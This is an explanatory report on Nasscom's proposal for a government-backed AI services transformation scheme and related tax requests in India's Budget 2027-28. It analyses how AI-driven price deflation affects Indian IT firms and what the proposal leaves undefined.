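# Nasscom's proposal for a government-backed AI transformation scheme in India's Budget 2027-28

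## Nasscom, India's IT services industry and the Union Budget

In November 2026 Nasscom, the trade body of India's technology industry, asked the Indian government to back a three-year AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme (the AI services scheme), which would help IT services firms develop and sell AI-based offerings and retrain their staff. Nasscom wants the commitment in the Union Budget for 2027-28, the central government's annual statement of spending and tax changes. Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026) reported the request on 23 November, along with others on hiring incentives, cybersecurity and employee stock options. None of these requests is government policy.

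### Who Nasscom speaks for

Nasscom says in the press release for its annual review, *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), that it has more than 3,500 member companies, from AI startups to multinationals, and that policy advocacy is one of its aims. Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Fractal, has chaired Nasscom since April 2026. He told Rediff in *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026) that the top priority was restoring the industry's revenue growth, and that Nasscom would look for policy support to build AI capacity. The Budget submission is part of that work.

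Nasscom also supplies most of the numbers about the industry, including some that the government uses. In February 2026, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a roadmap for the sector, *India's Technology Services* (2026), which takes its revenue figures from Nasscom's reviews. A Nasscom senior vice president and the heads of several large IT firms sat on the expert council behind the roadmap. Agreement between NITI Aayog and Nasscom about the state of the industry is therefore weaker corroboration than it looks.

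Nasscom's members do not all want the same things. Large exporters such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys sell to foreign corporations and can pay for much of their own AI development. Nasscom told the government that smaller service providers struggle to finance AI development, find specialists and take people off current projects for retraining. Product companies sell their own software instead of labour, and the unlisted ones care about the tax on employee shares because their staff can owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell.

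Global capability centres (GCCs) are offices in India through which multinationals do their own technology or business work. If an American bank enlarges its centre in Hyderabad, it may well bring in-house some work that it used to buy from an Indian exporter, and the two employers hire from the same pool of engineers. A subsidy for services firms does little for a GCC, which has no outside clients to win. For GCCs, Nasscom seeks tax certainty about foreign specialists, staff on secondment and global leadership roles, according to Prokerala's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026).

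This partly explains why the submission combines several requests. It also means that companies in the industry have different interests in how the government would design the AI services scheme, since large exporters could not claim any money reserved for small providers.

### How big the industry is

In its latest annual estimates, from February 2026, Nasscom put industry revenue at $315 billion for FY26 (April 2025 to March 2026), up 6.1% from $297 billion a year earlier.

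| Segment | What the firms do | FY26 revenue (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT services | Build, run and maintain software and systems for clients | $149 billion |
| Engineering R&D | Design and test products for other companies | $63 billion |
| Business process management | Run clients' back-office work, such as payroll or claims | $59 billion |
| Software products | Sell software of their own | $23 billion |
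| Hardware | Make and sell equipment | $21 billion |

IT services, which the AI services scheme is meant for, make up a little under half of the $315 billion total, so the headline figure overstates what is directly at stake in the proposal.

Exports came to $246 billion, or 78% of revenue. DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook* gives a share of 83.5%, which is roughly the share if hardware is excluded from total revenue. The domestic market was about $69 billion and grew 7.9%, faster than the 5.6% growth in exports.

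The industry employs 5.95 million people, up 2.3% from 5.82 million, according to Outlook Business. The net gain of about 135,000 jobs was almost the same as the previous year's. Revenue per employee is around $53,000, a crude average across very different businesses but a useful indication of the kind of work they do.

Nasscom raised its revenue estimate for the previous year from $282.6 billion to $297 billion, so comparing the new $315 billion figure with the original estimate overstates growth, at over 11%. NITI Aayog's roadmap still uses a revenue figure of about $265 billion, from Nasscom's 2025 review, and puts the sector at nearly 7% of India's GDP.

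### Selling engineers' time

India's IT services industry grew by billing foreign clients for its engineers' time. When a bank in New York needs its payments software maintained, for example, an Indian supplier assigns a team, mostly in Bengaluru or Pune with a few people at the bank's office, and bills the bank for their hours at an agreed rate. The rate is well below what the bank would pay for the same work at home, but comfortably above what the engineers cost the supplier. NITI Aayog lists this "cost arbitrage" among India's strengths, along with exports and engineering depth.

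A supplier's revenue under this model is a product of three numbers:

revenue = engineers × hours billed per engineer × hourly rate

A hypothetical contract with 100 engineers, each billing 1,800 hours a year at $30 an hour, brings in $5.4 million a year. If the client will not pay a higher rate, a supplier that wants 10% more revenue has to find ten more engineers' worth of billable work or cut the hours it pays staff for but does not bill to any client. The arithmetic is much the same for fixed-price contracts, because suppliers commonly set the price by estimating the hours.

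This export industry has grown mostly by hiring, which is why it employs nearly six million people. Training is expensive in a way that accounts do not show well, because a firm still pays its engineers while they train but cannot bill clients for that time. A large firm can absorb the cost, but a firm with forty engineers, all on client projects, may have to turn down work to retrain anyone. Nasscom describes this difficulty for its smaller members.

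The formula also shows why AI is awkward for suppliers that bill by the hour. If a tool lets 60 engineers do the work of 100, the bill in the example falls from $5.4 million to $3.24 million unless the supplier finds something else to charge for. One option is outcome-linked pricing, in which the client pays for a measured result instead of time. In a foreword to the roadmap, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog says the industry is already moving from billable hours towards such contracts.

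The old model worked very well for a long time. According to NITI Aayog, the sector grew 6–7% a year from 2015 to 2020, on the strength of cheap and capable engineers, and 11–13% a year from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic pushed companies everywhere to move more of their business online. But the model left the industry dependent on the United States, which buys almost 60% of the sector's exports and whose tighter visa rules make it harder and more expensive to place staff at a client's site. An Indian budget can change costs and incentives at home, but not American visa policy or demand.

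### How India makes its Budget

The Union Budget sets out what each ministry may spend in the coming financial year and changes tax law. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, usually presents it in a speech to Parliament on 1 February, two months before the financial year starts. Press reports give 1 February 2027 as the likely date for the next Budget.

Free Press Journal's *Union Budget 2027-28* (2026) gives the Budget timetable that the finance ministry's Budget Division sent to every ministry on 23 September 2026. Ministries had to submit their details by 6 October. From 12 October to 13 November they met the Department of Expenditure, the part of the finance ministry that controls spending, to revise the current year's figures and work out the next year's. After those meetings the department provisionally settles the 2027-28 estimates.

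The government consults outsiders in a separate series of meetings. Sitharaman met leading economists on 16 November and the IT sector on 19 November. The IT meeting was the sixth in the series, according to webindia123's *Finance Minister holds sixth pre-Budget consultation with IT sector* (2026). The Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and senior officials of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) also attended. Industry bodies send written submissions too, including Nasscom's recommendations.

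More than 200 participants from 13 sectors and groups took part in the pre-Budget consultations, as IANS's *Over 200 stakeholders from 13 sectors seek innovation-led growth in pre-Budget consultations* (2026) reports from an official statement. Their suggestions ranged from biofertilisers to a national campaign to have every child reading a newspaper by the end of Grade 5. IANS singles out one suggestion on AI, for sector-specific models that run well on locally available hardware, which differs from a scheme for services firms.

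The government has no duty to accept a submission, estimate its cost or even reply to it. Koli (2026), in *Union Budget 2027-28 Countdown Begins, Nirmala Sitharaman Holds Crucial Talks*, writes that what ministers hear in the consultations "may influence" policy, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

### The route for a spending scheme

The AI services scheme would need public money, which would have to come from a ministry's budget, most naturally MeitY's. MeitY officials would have to argue for the scheme, and the Department of Expenditure would have to agree to a sum. That sum would then go into MeitY's demand for grants, the request for funds that each ministry puts to Parliament. The lower house, the Lok Sabha, votes on the demands, and an Appropriation Act then allows the government to draw the money.

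After a new scheme is announced in the Budget speech, the government normally still has to appraise its costs and design, get approval from the minister or, if the scheme is large, from the Cabinet, and set rules on who can apply and for what. The first payment can come many months after the announcement. The cybersecurity support that Nasscom wants for small firms would go through the same steps.

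Nasscom's request may still be in time for the Budget. The ministries' meetings on their estimates ended ten days before the press reported the request, but the estimates are provisional until the Budget. Nasscom also worded the request carefully, asking for a commitment "to develop" the scheme, with MeitY and the finance ministry to design the funding together with industry. Sitharaman could grant that with a sentence in the speech and a token allocation, and leave substantial funding for later. That would be a much smaller win for Nasscom than "three-year scheme" suggests.

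### The route for a tax change

The requests on hiring incentives and employee stock options require changes to the wording of the income-tax law, not an allocation, and they go to the Department of Revenue, which is also in the finance ministry. *Pre-budget meetings to begin soon; industry bodies send tax wishlist* (Mondal, 2026) describes senior officials there as "inundated" with requests from industry.

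Within that department, the Central Board of Direct Taxes (CBDT) handles income tax. The requests in the news during November were mostly about the taxation of share sales, and Business Standard's *CBDT chief says LTCG, STT proposals under review ahead of Union Budget* (2026) reports that the board is examining them. Nasscom's tax requests therefore compete for attention with the more publicised requests of investors and stock-market firms.

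If the government accepts a change, its drafters write a clause into the Finance Bill, which the minister introduces on the same day as the Budget speech. Parliament debates and passes the bill, usually before the new financial year begins, and the resulting Finance Act amends the tax law. The bill is sometimes amended along the way, but a government with a majority rarely loses a vote on it, so a lobby mainly needs to persuade officials and the minister before 1 February.

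At a tax conference in Bengaluru in September 2026, Sitharaman asked industry to bring drafted alternatives instead of general grievances, and to quantify what a provision costs to comply with, how many taxpayers it affects and what a change would do to revenue. She said a problem presented with a considered substitute "travels much further within the government", according to The New Indian Express' *FM asks industry to offer quantified tax alternatives, not just grievances* (2026).

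She has good reason to want the numbers. The government can cap a spending scheme by stopping payments when the allocation runs out, but a tax deduction has no ceiling unless the law sets one. Every employer that meets the conditions can claim it, and the finance ministry learns the full cost in uncollected tax only afterwards.

### The new Income-tax Act

These tax requests would amend the Income-tax Act, 2025, which replaced the Income-tax Act, 1961 on 1 April 2026. The new Act has 536 sections, while the old one had grown to more than 800. Parliament intended it mainly to put the law in plainer language and a better order while keeping most of the policy unchanged.

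Nearly all the section numbers have changed as a result. The extra deduction for employers who hire additional staff, which Nasscom wants to widen, is now Section 146. It was Section 80JJAA under the 1961 Act, and much of the published guidance and commentary still uses that number. Outlook Business' *Budget 2026* records that Nasscom also asked for larger hiring deductions before the previous Budget, when the 1961 Act was still in force.

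## What Nasscom proposed in November 2026

Press reports quote only a few lines of Nasscom's submission, including two sentences in Business Standard about the AI services scheme. Nasscom asks the government to commit to the scheme in the Budget, run it for an initial three years, and have MeitY and the finance ministry design it with industry. The scheme would support developing and selling technology, including offerings that earn licence, subscription, usage-based or outcome-linked revenue and are "built and operated from India". Nasscom also wants a training component and extra help for smaller firms. On 3 December, Business Today's *Union Budget 2027* (2026) still described the industry's requests as proposals.

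### The three-year commitment

Nasscom is asking now because AI is changing what clients want, how firms deliver the work and how they charge for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). It means both generative AI, which produces text and code, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Firms have to pay for reusable AI offerings and for retraining before the new business earns anything, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*.

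The reports give no start date for the three years. If the scheme follows the financial year, it would run from April 2027 to March 2030, and officials would probably spend much of the first year appraising and approving it and writing its rules. A firm might then have two years to apply, build something and find buyers for it. If the three years begin when applications open, firms would get the full three years, but most of the spending would fall in later Budgets. The word "initial" suggests Nasscom already has an extension in mind.

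Letting industry help with the design makes good practical sense because firms know much better than officials what it costs to turn a client project into a product. But those firms would also help write the conditions on which they receive public money. Unlike a firm with forty engineers, large exporters have policy staff who can attend months of meetings. The reports mention no role for workers, clients or an independent evaluator.

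### What the money would support

The four kinds of revenue in Nasscom's list are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a firm in Pune builds software that reads motor insurance claims and settles the simple ones. It could charge a foreign insurer in any of these ways (the prices are invented):

| Revenue type | What the insurer pays for | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | The right to run the software on its own systems | $400,000 once |
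| Subscription | Access for as long as it keeps paying | $15,000 a month |
| Usage-based | Each claim the software reads | 40 cents a claim |
| Outcome-linked | Each claim settled correctly without a human adjuster | $2 a claim |

None of these prices depends on how many engineers the supplier employs. If the insurer's volume grows from one million claims a year to three million, usage-based revenue rises from $400,000 to $1.2 million, and most of the supplier's extra cost is computing. Under hourly billing, the supplier would have needed more people to earn that extra revenue.

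The list omits hourly billing, but the word "including" means it is not exhaustive. A firm that gives its programmers AI coding tools and still bills by the hour could argue that it is also developing technology. If MeitY agreed, much of the money could go on tools that firms are buying anyway. If MeitY made the four revenue types a condition, the scheme would push firms towards a different kind of business, which seems closer to what Nasscom means by "transformation".

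"Commercialisation" is a vaguer term than "development". It could cover a trial at a client's office, the security certification that a foreign bank requires, or the salary of a salesperson in Chicago. An official can check development costs against timesheets and invoices, but would struggle to tell commercialisation from ordinary marketing.

The phrase "built and operated from India" fits an argument that Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, had made six weeks earlier. In *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls*, Nambiar (2026) argued that more of the industry's architectures and products should come from India because the link between revenue and headcount is weakening. The phrase specifies where people do the work but does not require an Indian company to own the software, so a firm could meet it while its foreign parent held all the intellectual property.

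### Training on real projects

Nasscom wants to tie learning programmes to "supervised project deployment". For example, a software tester might take an eight-week course on checking the output of AI agents, then spend four months on a client's project, working under someone who already does the job. This would help existing staff move into new roles and give new entrants practical experience.

This design offsets part of the cost of training, because a trainee on a project does some useful work, which the client may pay for. Unlike a classroom course, it requires an AI project, a client who accepts a learner on the team, and a supervisor with time to spare. The supervisors would be experienced AI engineers, whose time firms are least willing to give up.

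Firms already put new recruits to work under senior colleagues, so the rules would have to distinguish extra training from existing practice that firms had merely relabelled. They would also have to specify how advanced the training must be. Nasscom said in June that more than 2 million professionals had AI skills but only 100,000 to 200,000 were trained in advanced ones, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). A scheme that paid for basic courses could report very large numbers of trainees without adding much to the number trained in advanced skills.

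### Extra help for smaller firms

Nasscom recommends shared technical facilities, specialist support and collaborative projects to help smaller providers. Shared facilities might mean computing power and test systems that several firms use in turn. Specialist support could be an engineer or a lawyer whom a firm consults for a few days instead of hiring. Collaborative projects might involve several small companies building one product together.

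These measures would help with equipment and expertise, but would do less about the working time firms lose to training. For example, a firm with 40 engineers who each bill 1,800 hours a year at $30 an hour has revenue of $2.16 million. If it sends four of them on a three-month course, it loses about $54,000 in billing. That is 2.5% of revenue, but a quarter of the year's profit at a 10% margin. A shared laboratory does not replace that income, though training on a live project might replace some of it if the firm has a suitable one.

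Firms working on a joint project would also need to agree on who owns the result before they start. Five firms that build a claims tool together, for example, will compete for the same insurers afterwards. The reports do not mention any rule on ownership.

### What the request leaves open

For a spending request, the published part of the proposal is thin. The table lists the main gaps.

| Not stated in the press reports | What depends on it |
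| --- | --- |
| Total cost | Whether the scheme reaches thousands of firms or a few dozen |
| Form of support: grant, reimbursement, loan or tax credit | Which firms can make use of it |
| Eligibility | Whether foreign-owned companies, GCCs and product start-ups can apply |
| Caps on each recipient | How much of the money a few large exporters could take |
| Measures of success | Whether anyone could tell after three years that it had worked |
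| Jobs target | Whether a firm that cuts its workforce keeps the money |

Industry bodies normally leave such details to the ministries, but without them readers cannot estimate how much investment the AI services scheme would support. They can do so for a finished scheme such as MeitY's support for semiconductor plants, which began with a proposed outlay of ₹76,000 crore (a crore is 10 million) and pays 50% of project cost for chip factories, according to PRS Legislative Research.

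A hypothetical training subsidy of ₹10,000 each for one million workers, about a sixth of the industry's workforce, would cost ₹1,000 crore. The 2026-27 Budget provided the same amount for the second phase of the semiconductor mission. But ₹10,000 is small compared with the cost of taking an engineer off client work for three months.

The form of support matters most to firms with little cash. Suppose a small company plans an AI project costing ₹2 crore and the government agrees to bear half:

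- With a grant in advance, the company receives ₹1 crore at the start and has to find the other crore itself. The government loses its money if the project fails.
- With reimbursement, the company spends the full ₹2 crore first and claims half of it back, perhaps a year later. It still needs the finance that it could not get.
- A loan provides cash at the start, but the company owes it back even if nobody buys the product.
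- A tax credit is worth only as much as the tax the company owes. On a profit of ₹60 lakh (a lakh is 100,000), the tax is about ₹15 lakh, so ₹85 lakh of the credit is useless that year unless the law allows a refund or lets the company carry it forward.

Grants or loans seem to fit the difficulties Nasscom describes for small firms. A finance ministry worried about false claims has good reason to prefer reimbursement, but that would suit large exporters better than small firms.

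A cap on how much each company can receive would leave more money for the others. If the government paid half of all AI development spending without a cap, an exporter that spent ₹1,000 crore would receive ₹500 crore, as much as 500 small companies receiving ₹1 crore each.

A jobs target would be awkward for Nasscom, which presents AI as a reason for India to create high-skilled jobs. The kinds of revenue it wants to support appeal to firms because they can grow without much hiring. A firm could meet all the scheme's requirements, double its subscription income and still end up employing fewer people. A target for the number of people who move into new roles would fit the proposal better than one for total employment, although it would also be easier to meet without real change.

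### Four companies that might apply

The reports describe the beneficiaries differently. Free Press Journal refers to "Indian technology services companies", while Business Standard and IANS's report on the submission refer more broadly to technology companies. The government's nearest definition is in NITI Aayog's roadmap, which defines the industry as firms that design, build, implement, manage and support technology solutions for clients. MeitY could choose any of these or write its own definition. Its choice would affect who qualifies, as four hypothetical applicants show.

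**A large listed exporter** fits every version because it is an Indian company with outside clients and most of its engineers in India. It is less clear which of its products would count. According to Nasscom, as IANS reported in June, around 85% of technology service providers already had agentic AI platforms, and nearly a quarter of firms had moved AI projects from pilot to production. If support for commercialisation extends to existing platforms, public money would help a profitable company sell something it has already paid to build. A rule limiting support to new development would avoid this, though firms can easily present the next version of a product as a new one.

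Location can also be hard to determine. If a German client insists that its data stay in Frankfurt, the exporter's engineers in Bengaluru may run the software on servers in Frankfurt. The software is then operated *from* India but not *in* India, which Nasscom's wording seems to allow. A product designed in New Jersey and coded in Chennai is harder to classify.

A 40-person service firm is also covered, and Nasscom recommended shared facilities with such companies in mind. The eligibility conditions are more likely to be a problem for it. If applicants need an AI product with paying customers, or several years of development spending, a firm that has only ever billed for its engineers' time will not qualify, even though the scheme is meant to change firms like this.

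The reports do not define "smaller" either. MeitY might use the legal definition of a micro, small or medium enterprise (MSME), which sets limits on investment and turnover. That definition would suit this industry poorly because the rules exclude exports from turnover. A company with a thousand engineers, little equipment and only foreign clients could qualify as an MSME and compete with the 40-person firm for the same help.

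**A foreign company's GCC** is the least clear case of the four. It clearly builds and operates software from India, as exporters do. It is debatable whether it provides services to clients, because its only customer is usually its parent. But the GCC is often legally a separate Indian company that invoices the parent for its work, and Indian tax rules treat that work as IT services. So a GCC could argue that it qualifies, at least for the training money.

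Many GCCs would apply. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, counts more than 1,800 of them, including over 500 that work solely on AI. MeitY could keep them out by excluding companies that sell only within their own group. Excluding all foreign-owned companies would also shut out Accenture and Cognizant, which have their headquarters abroad but employ hundreds of thousands of people in India and sell to outside clients.

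A start-up that resells a foreign AI model easily meets the revenue test. For example, a Bengaluru company might buy access to an American model and sell it to Indian hospitals, by subscription, as an assistant for writing discharge notes. Free Press Journal's report covers "AI services and products", so the company need not be a traditional services firm. Whether its product is "built" in India depends on what it has added to the model. Its own name and a markup would hardly count, but medical vocabularies, links to hospital records and checks for dangerous errors would amount to a good deal of building.

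Perhaps ₹60 of every ₹100 that a hospital pays goes to the American supplier, so a subsidy on the start-up's total costs would go partly to a foreign company. Banning foreign models would be too strict, because large exporters build on the same models and would also lose their eligibility. A minimum share of Indian value is a more workable test. India's public procurement rules already have one, which gives the highest preference to suppliers with at least 50% local content. However, that share is much harder to measure in software than in a pump or a train carriage.

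### The rest of the package

Nasscom's other requests are more specific. It wants to raise the monthly pay ceiling for the extra hiring deduction under Section 146 from ₹25,000 to ₹1 lakh, and to postpone the tax on employee stock options in unlisted companies. It also wants a cybersecurity programme for MSMEs, to which the firms would contribute. It proposed capping that programme's initial allocation, which would reassure the finance ministry. The reported text of the AI services scheme includes no such cap.

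For GCCs, Nasscom wants the government to build on the previous Budget's changes to transfer pricing, the rules on what related companies charge each other. A GCC must charge its parent a realistic price, because undercharging would reduce the profit India can tax. Budget 2026-27 put several kinds of IT work into one category with a "safe harbour" margin of 15.5% and raised the eligibility threshold from ₹300 crore to ₹2,000 crore, according to *Budget 2026: India Tech Moment, Says Nasscom* (2026), by the news agency PTI. A qualifying GCC that spends ₹100 crore can charge its parent ₹115.5 crore, pay tax on the ₹15.5 crore and expect tax officers to accept the price. The safe harbour covers tax on the GCC's own profit but doesn't settle whether India can also tax the parent.

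### Visiting staff and the tax on GCCs

India normally taxes a foreign company's business profits only if they are connected with a *permanent establishment*, meaning a sufficiently substantial presence in India. This can be an office, an agent who regularly concludes contracts for the company or, under many of India's tax treaties, employees who provide services in the country for long enough.

If an American bank sends a payments specialist to its Hyderabad GCC for ten weeks, or lends the GCC a manager for two years while keeping the manager on its own payroll, a tax officer may argue that the bank itself is now doing business in Hyderabad and owes tax on part of its profits. In a 2007 case about Morgan Stanley, India's Supreme Court held that staff on loan to the Indian company could create a permanent establishment (a taxable presence), but that visitors who merely checked the quality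 of its work did not. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026) lists this exposure, and disputes over how much profit to tax, among the factors that complicate otherwise strong cases for investing in India.

Nasscom wants a safeguard so that temporary visits and cross-border management duties do not automatically lead to these disputes. Under the reported proposal, foreign staff who spend no more than 90 days in India in any 12 months would not create a permanent establishment. The 90-day figure comes from 林 (2026), *印度科技商會爭取三年AI轉型計畫 倡議放寬員工配股課稅*, a Taiwanese news report that relays reporting by the Indian business newspaper Mint.

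American companies would gain a lot from this because the India–US tax treaty has a 90-day test for services to unrelated clients but no minimum period for services to a related company such as a GCC. But the safeguard would not help the manager on a two-year secondment. It is also unclear whether the limit would apply to each visitor or to all visitors combined. Ten specialists who each stay for 20 days would be well within an individual limit, but their combined stay would be 200 days.

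Nasscom had also raised permanent establishments before the previous Budget, when it asked the government to clarify that a foreign cloud company does not create one by using an Indian data centre, according to Outlook Business. Budget 2026-27 then proposed a tax exemption for cloud companies until 2047, New India Samachar reports. The government had its own reasons for wanting data-centre investment, so Nasscom can claim only some of the credit for the proposal.

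### Restructurings and tax disputes

Nasscom also wants tax-neutral treatment for qualifying mergers and fast-track demergers, so that a company can combine businesses or split one off without owing tax on a transfer that brings in no cash. It also asks for simpler procedures for tax appeals, refunds and stays (orders that suspend collection of a disputed tax during an appeal).

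## How AI changes the work Indian IT firms sell, and what adapting costs

Nasscom's case for the AI services scheme rests on two claims. The first is that AI is changing what clients buy and how they want to pay for it. The second is that firms must spend on technology and retraining well before the new business pays. They must also keep serving existing clients in the meantime, according to Business Standard's report on the submission. Good evidence supports the first claim, although AI seems to account for only part of the industry's slow growth. The second claim applies much more to small firms than to large ones.

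### AI deflation in a single contract

AI deflation is the fall in revenue from existing work when AI cuts the labour needed and clients demand lower prices. Suppose a client pays $10 million a year for 200 engineers, or $50,000 each. That price is realistic, because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) has annualised revenue of about $51,000 per employee. It had revenue of $7.642 billion in the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026), and 598,056 employees, according to Prokerala's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

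If AI tools make each engineer 25% more productive, the same work takes 200 ÷ 1.25 = 160 engineers. If the client insists on receiving the whole saving, which the industry calls full pass-back, revenue drops to 160 × $50,000 = $8 million.

Revenue has fallen by 20%, but the supplier needs 25% more work to stand still, because it has to find $2 million on a base of $8 million. The gap widens quickly as the price cuts get deeper:

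| Price cut | Engineers needed, out of 200 | Extra work needed to restore revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 160 | 25% |
| 25% | 150 | 33% |
| 30% | 140 | 43% |
| 40% | 120 | 67% |

The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25% to 30% less, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). Cuts of that size fall in the middle of this table.

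The supplier loses the most revenue when it passes the whole saving on to the client. If it keeps half, revenue falls only to $9 million, and it needs 11% more work to make up the loss. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that some clients prefer other terms, such as more work for the same money or a share of the productivity gains.

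### From one contract to the whole industry

The Japanese brokerage Nomura expects AI-led price deflation to reduce Indian IT services companies' revenue by 3–4% in FY27, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) puts the pressure from AI at 2–3% a year. If Nomura's range applied to the whole $149 billion IT services segment, the loss would be roughly $4.5–6 billion.

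These percentages are small next to price cuts of 25% or more, partly because contracts last for years and only some come up for renewal in any one year. Clients also got renewal discounts before AI. Nomura puts those at 15–25%, against AI-related savings of 25–40% now, so AI has added roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. If a fifth of a supplier's business comes up for renewal each year (an assumption), the extra discount costs 2–3% of revenue a year, close to the published estimates.

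Dhruvaraj reports that some clients are reopening contracts before the renewal date, mostly for software development, testing and maintenance. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told her that this was becoming more common but was not yet widespread, and that most of these clients were large enterprises able to measure what AI had saved. If the practice spreads, more contracts will be repriced each year, so the annual drag will grow even if the discounts don't.

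Brokerages disagree about whether the pricing pressure will ease. Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, since much of the business has already gone through one round of price cuts. Systematix, an Indian brokerage, found the pressure broadly stable in the September quarter but thinks it could intensify as AI models become more efficient, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Nomura's forecast holds only if there is no comparable second round. That seems optimistic while coding tools are still improving quickly, because a client that got a 25% discount this year can ask for another at the next renewal.

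### What firms reported for the September quarter

Large firms grew slowly in Q2 FY27, while their AI revenue grew fast. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Growth is over the previous quarter and in constant currency, which strips out changes in exchange rates.

| Firm | Revenue growth | AI revenue | Employees | Company's growth forecast |
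| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCS | 0.5% | $3.1 billion annualised, over 10% of revenue | Up 4,258 | None given |
| Infosys | 1.2% | 10.5% of revenue | Up 4,480 | 1–2% for FY27, cut from 1.5–3% |
| HCLTech | 2.3% | $219 million in the quarter ("advanced AI") | Added 6,450 | 2.5–4% for FY27 |
| Wipro | Flat | No comparable figure | Down 6,716 | –1.5% to 0.5% for the next quarter |

The rupee has weakened, so revenue growth looks much higher in rupees than in constant currency. Infosys's revenue rose 11% from a year earlier in rupees, as IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026) reports, but only 1.5% in constant currency.

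The AI columns are not comparable between firms. HCLTech counts only what it calls advanced AI. In January 2026, another firm's management said its AI revenue included the data work that AI projects require but excluded AI used internally for software engineering and testing (Business Today, 2026). Including data work is reasonable, but some of the growth in AI revenue may be relabelling, because cleaning up a client's customer records would have counted as ordinary data engineering a few years ago.

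Infosys's revenue from everything other than AI fell as its AI revenue grew. AI's share of revenue rose from 8.2% to 10.5% in one quarter, on total revenue of $5.145 billion, according to Gandharv (2026), in *Infosys Q2 Earnings*. Total revenue grew 1.2%, so AI revenue rose by about $123 million while all other revenue fell by about $62 million, or 1.3%.

In Mint's *TCS, Accenture AI boom cannibalizes future growth* (2025), the bank BMO argued that generative AI revenue was replacing other revenue and would not create net new spending in 2026. HFS Research, which studies outsourcing, described AI work in the April–June quarter as increasingly replacing traditional outsourcing. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) raised the question of whether the September results showed the same replacement. At Infosys, the replacement was only partial in that quarter. The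 revenue figures don't show why the other revenue fell, because they look the same whether a client cancelled an old project to save money or moved its budget into AI.

Acquisitions hide some of the weakness. The brokerage Kotak had expected Infosys's guidance to include 1.7 percentage points from companies it had bought. If that is still right, guidance of 1–2% means that growth excluding acquisitions, or organic growth, would be between –0.7% and 0.3%. BNP Paribas found the same pattern in the results of five large and ten mid-sized firms. Cuts to headline guidance looked modest, but cuts to organic guidance were sharper, according to Prokerala's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). The review also found that clients were demanding their share of productivity gains, which shrank older lines of business. Still, 60% of the firms beat low revenue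 expectations.

Headcount figures give little support to the idea that AI is already reducing employment at Indian IT firms. Only Wipro's workforce shrank. But much of the growth elsewhere was probably seasonal, since campus recruits mostly join in the September and December quarters, as the consultant Ramkumar Ramamoorthy pointed out in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026). Of the 6,450 people HCLTech added, 6,136 were new graduates. Infosys had only 551 more employees than a year before. Seasonal hiring explains the growth at TCS less well, because this was its third quarter of additions, according to Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026).

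Some mid-sized firms grew much faster than the four largest in April–June. Revenue rose 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, compared with 1–3% at the big four, Tuoi Tre News reports. Kotak said AI had mainly hurt the biggest incumbents, according to *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). This makes sense because a firm with little maintenance work has little to discount and can use AI to underbid suppliers that have a lot of it.

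AI is moving business between Indian IT firms as well as shrinking some of it. Persistent and Coforge have adapted so far without the scheme Nasscom proposes, but both are far larger than the forty-engineer companies that struggle to free anyone for training.

### How much of the slowdown is due to AI

The industry was already slowing when AI deflation arrived. Revenue at the firms that the rating agency ICRA follows grew 3.6% in FY2025, and ICRA's *IT Services* (2026) describes AI as a new disruptor on top of a slowdown that had lasted several quarters. IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) describes a four-year slowdown that AI, weak discretionary spending and geopolitical uncertainty are now deepening. Discretionary spending goes to projects that clients can easily put off, such as a new app or a redesign of internal systems.

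A crude comparison suggests that more of the slowdown in growth came before AI deflation than after it. NITI Aayog put growth before the pandemic at 6–7% a year. By FY2025 it had fallen to 3.6% in ICRA's sample, a loss of about three percentage points, most of it probably unrelated to AI. The big four grew 1–3% in April–June 2026, which implies a further loss of between half a point and two and a half points.

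However, the three figures cover different sets of firms, and growth might have recovered by now without AI, in which case AI would account for a larger share of the slowdown. New problems unrelated to AI also arose in 2026. Nomura lists high energy prices and an uncertain world economy, and *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) names both the Middle East conflict and AI pricing as causes of median growth of only about 0.35% in the June quarter.

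The published reports give no figure for the work that has moved to GCCs. CLSA, another brokerage, calls GCCs a "structural pressure" on IT firms, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). CLSA also found no evidence that AI had caused a major drop in large deals or in large global companies' IT services budgets.

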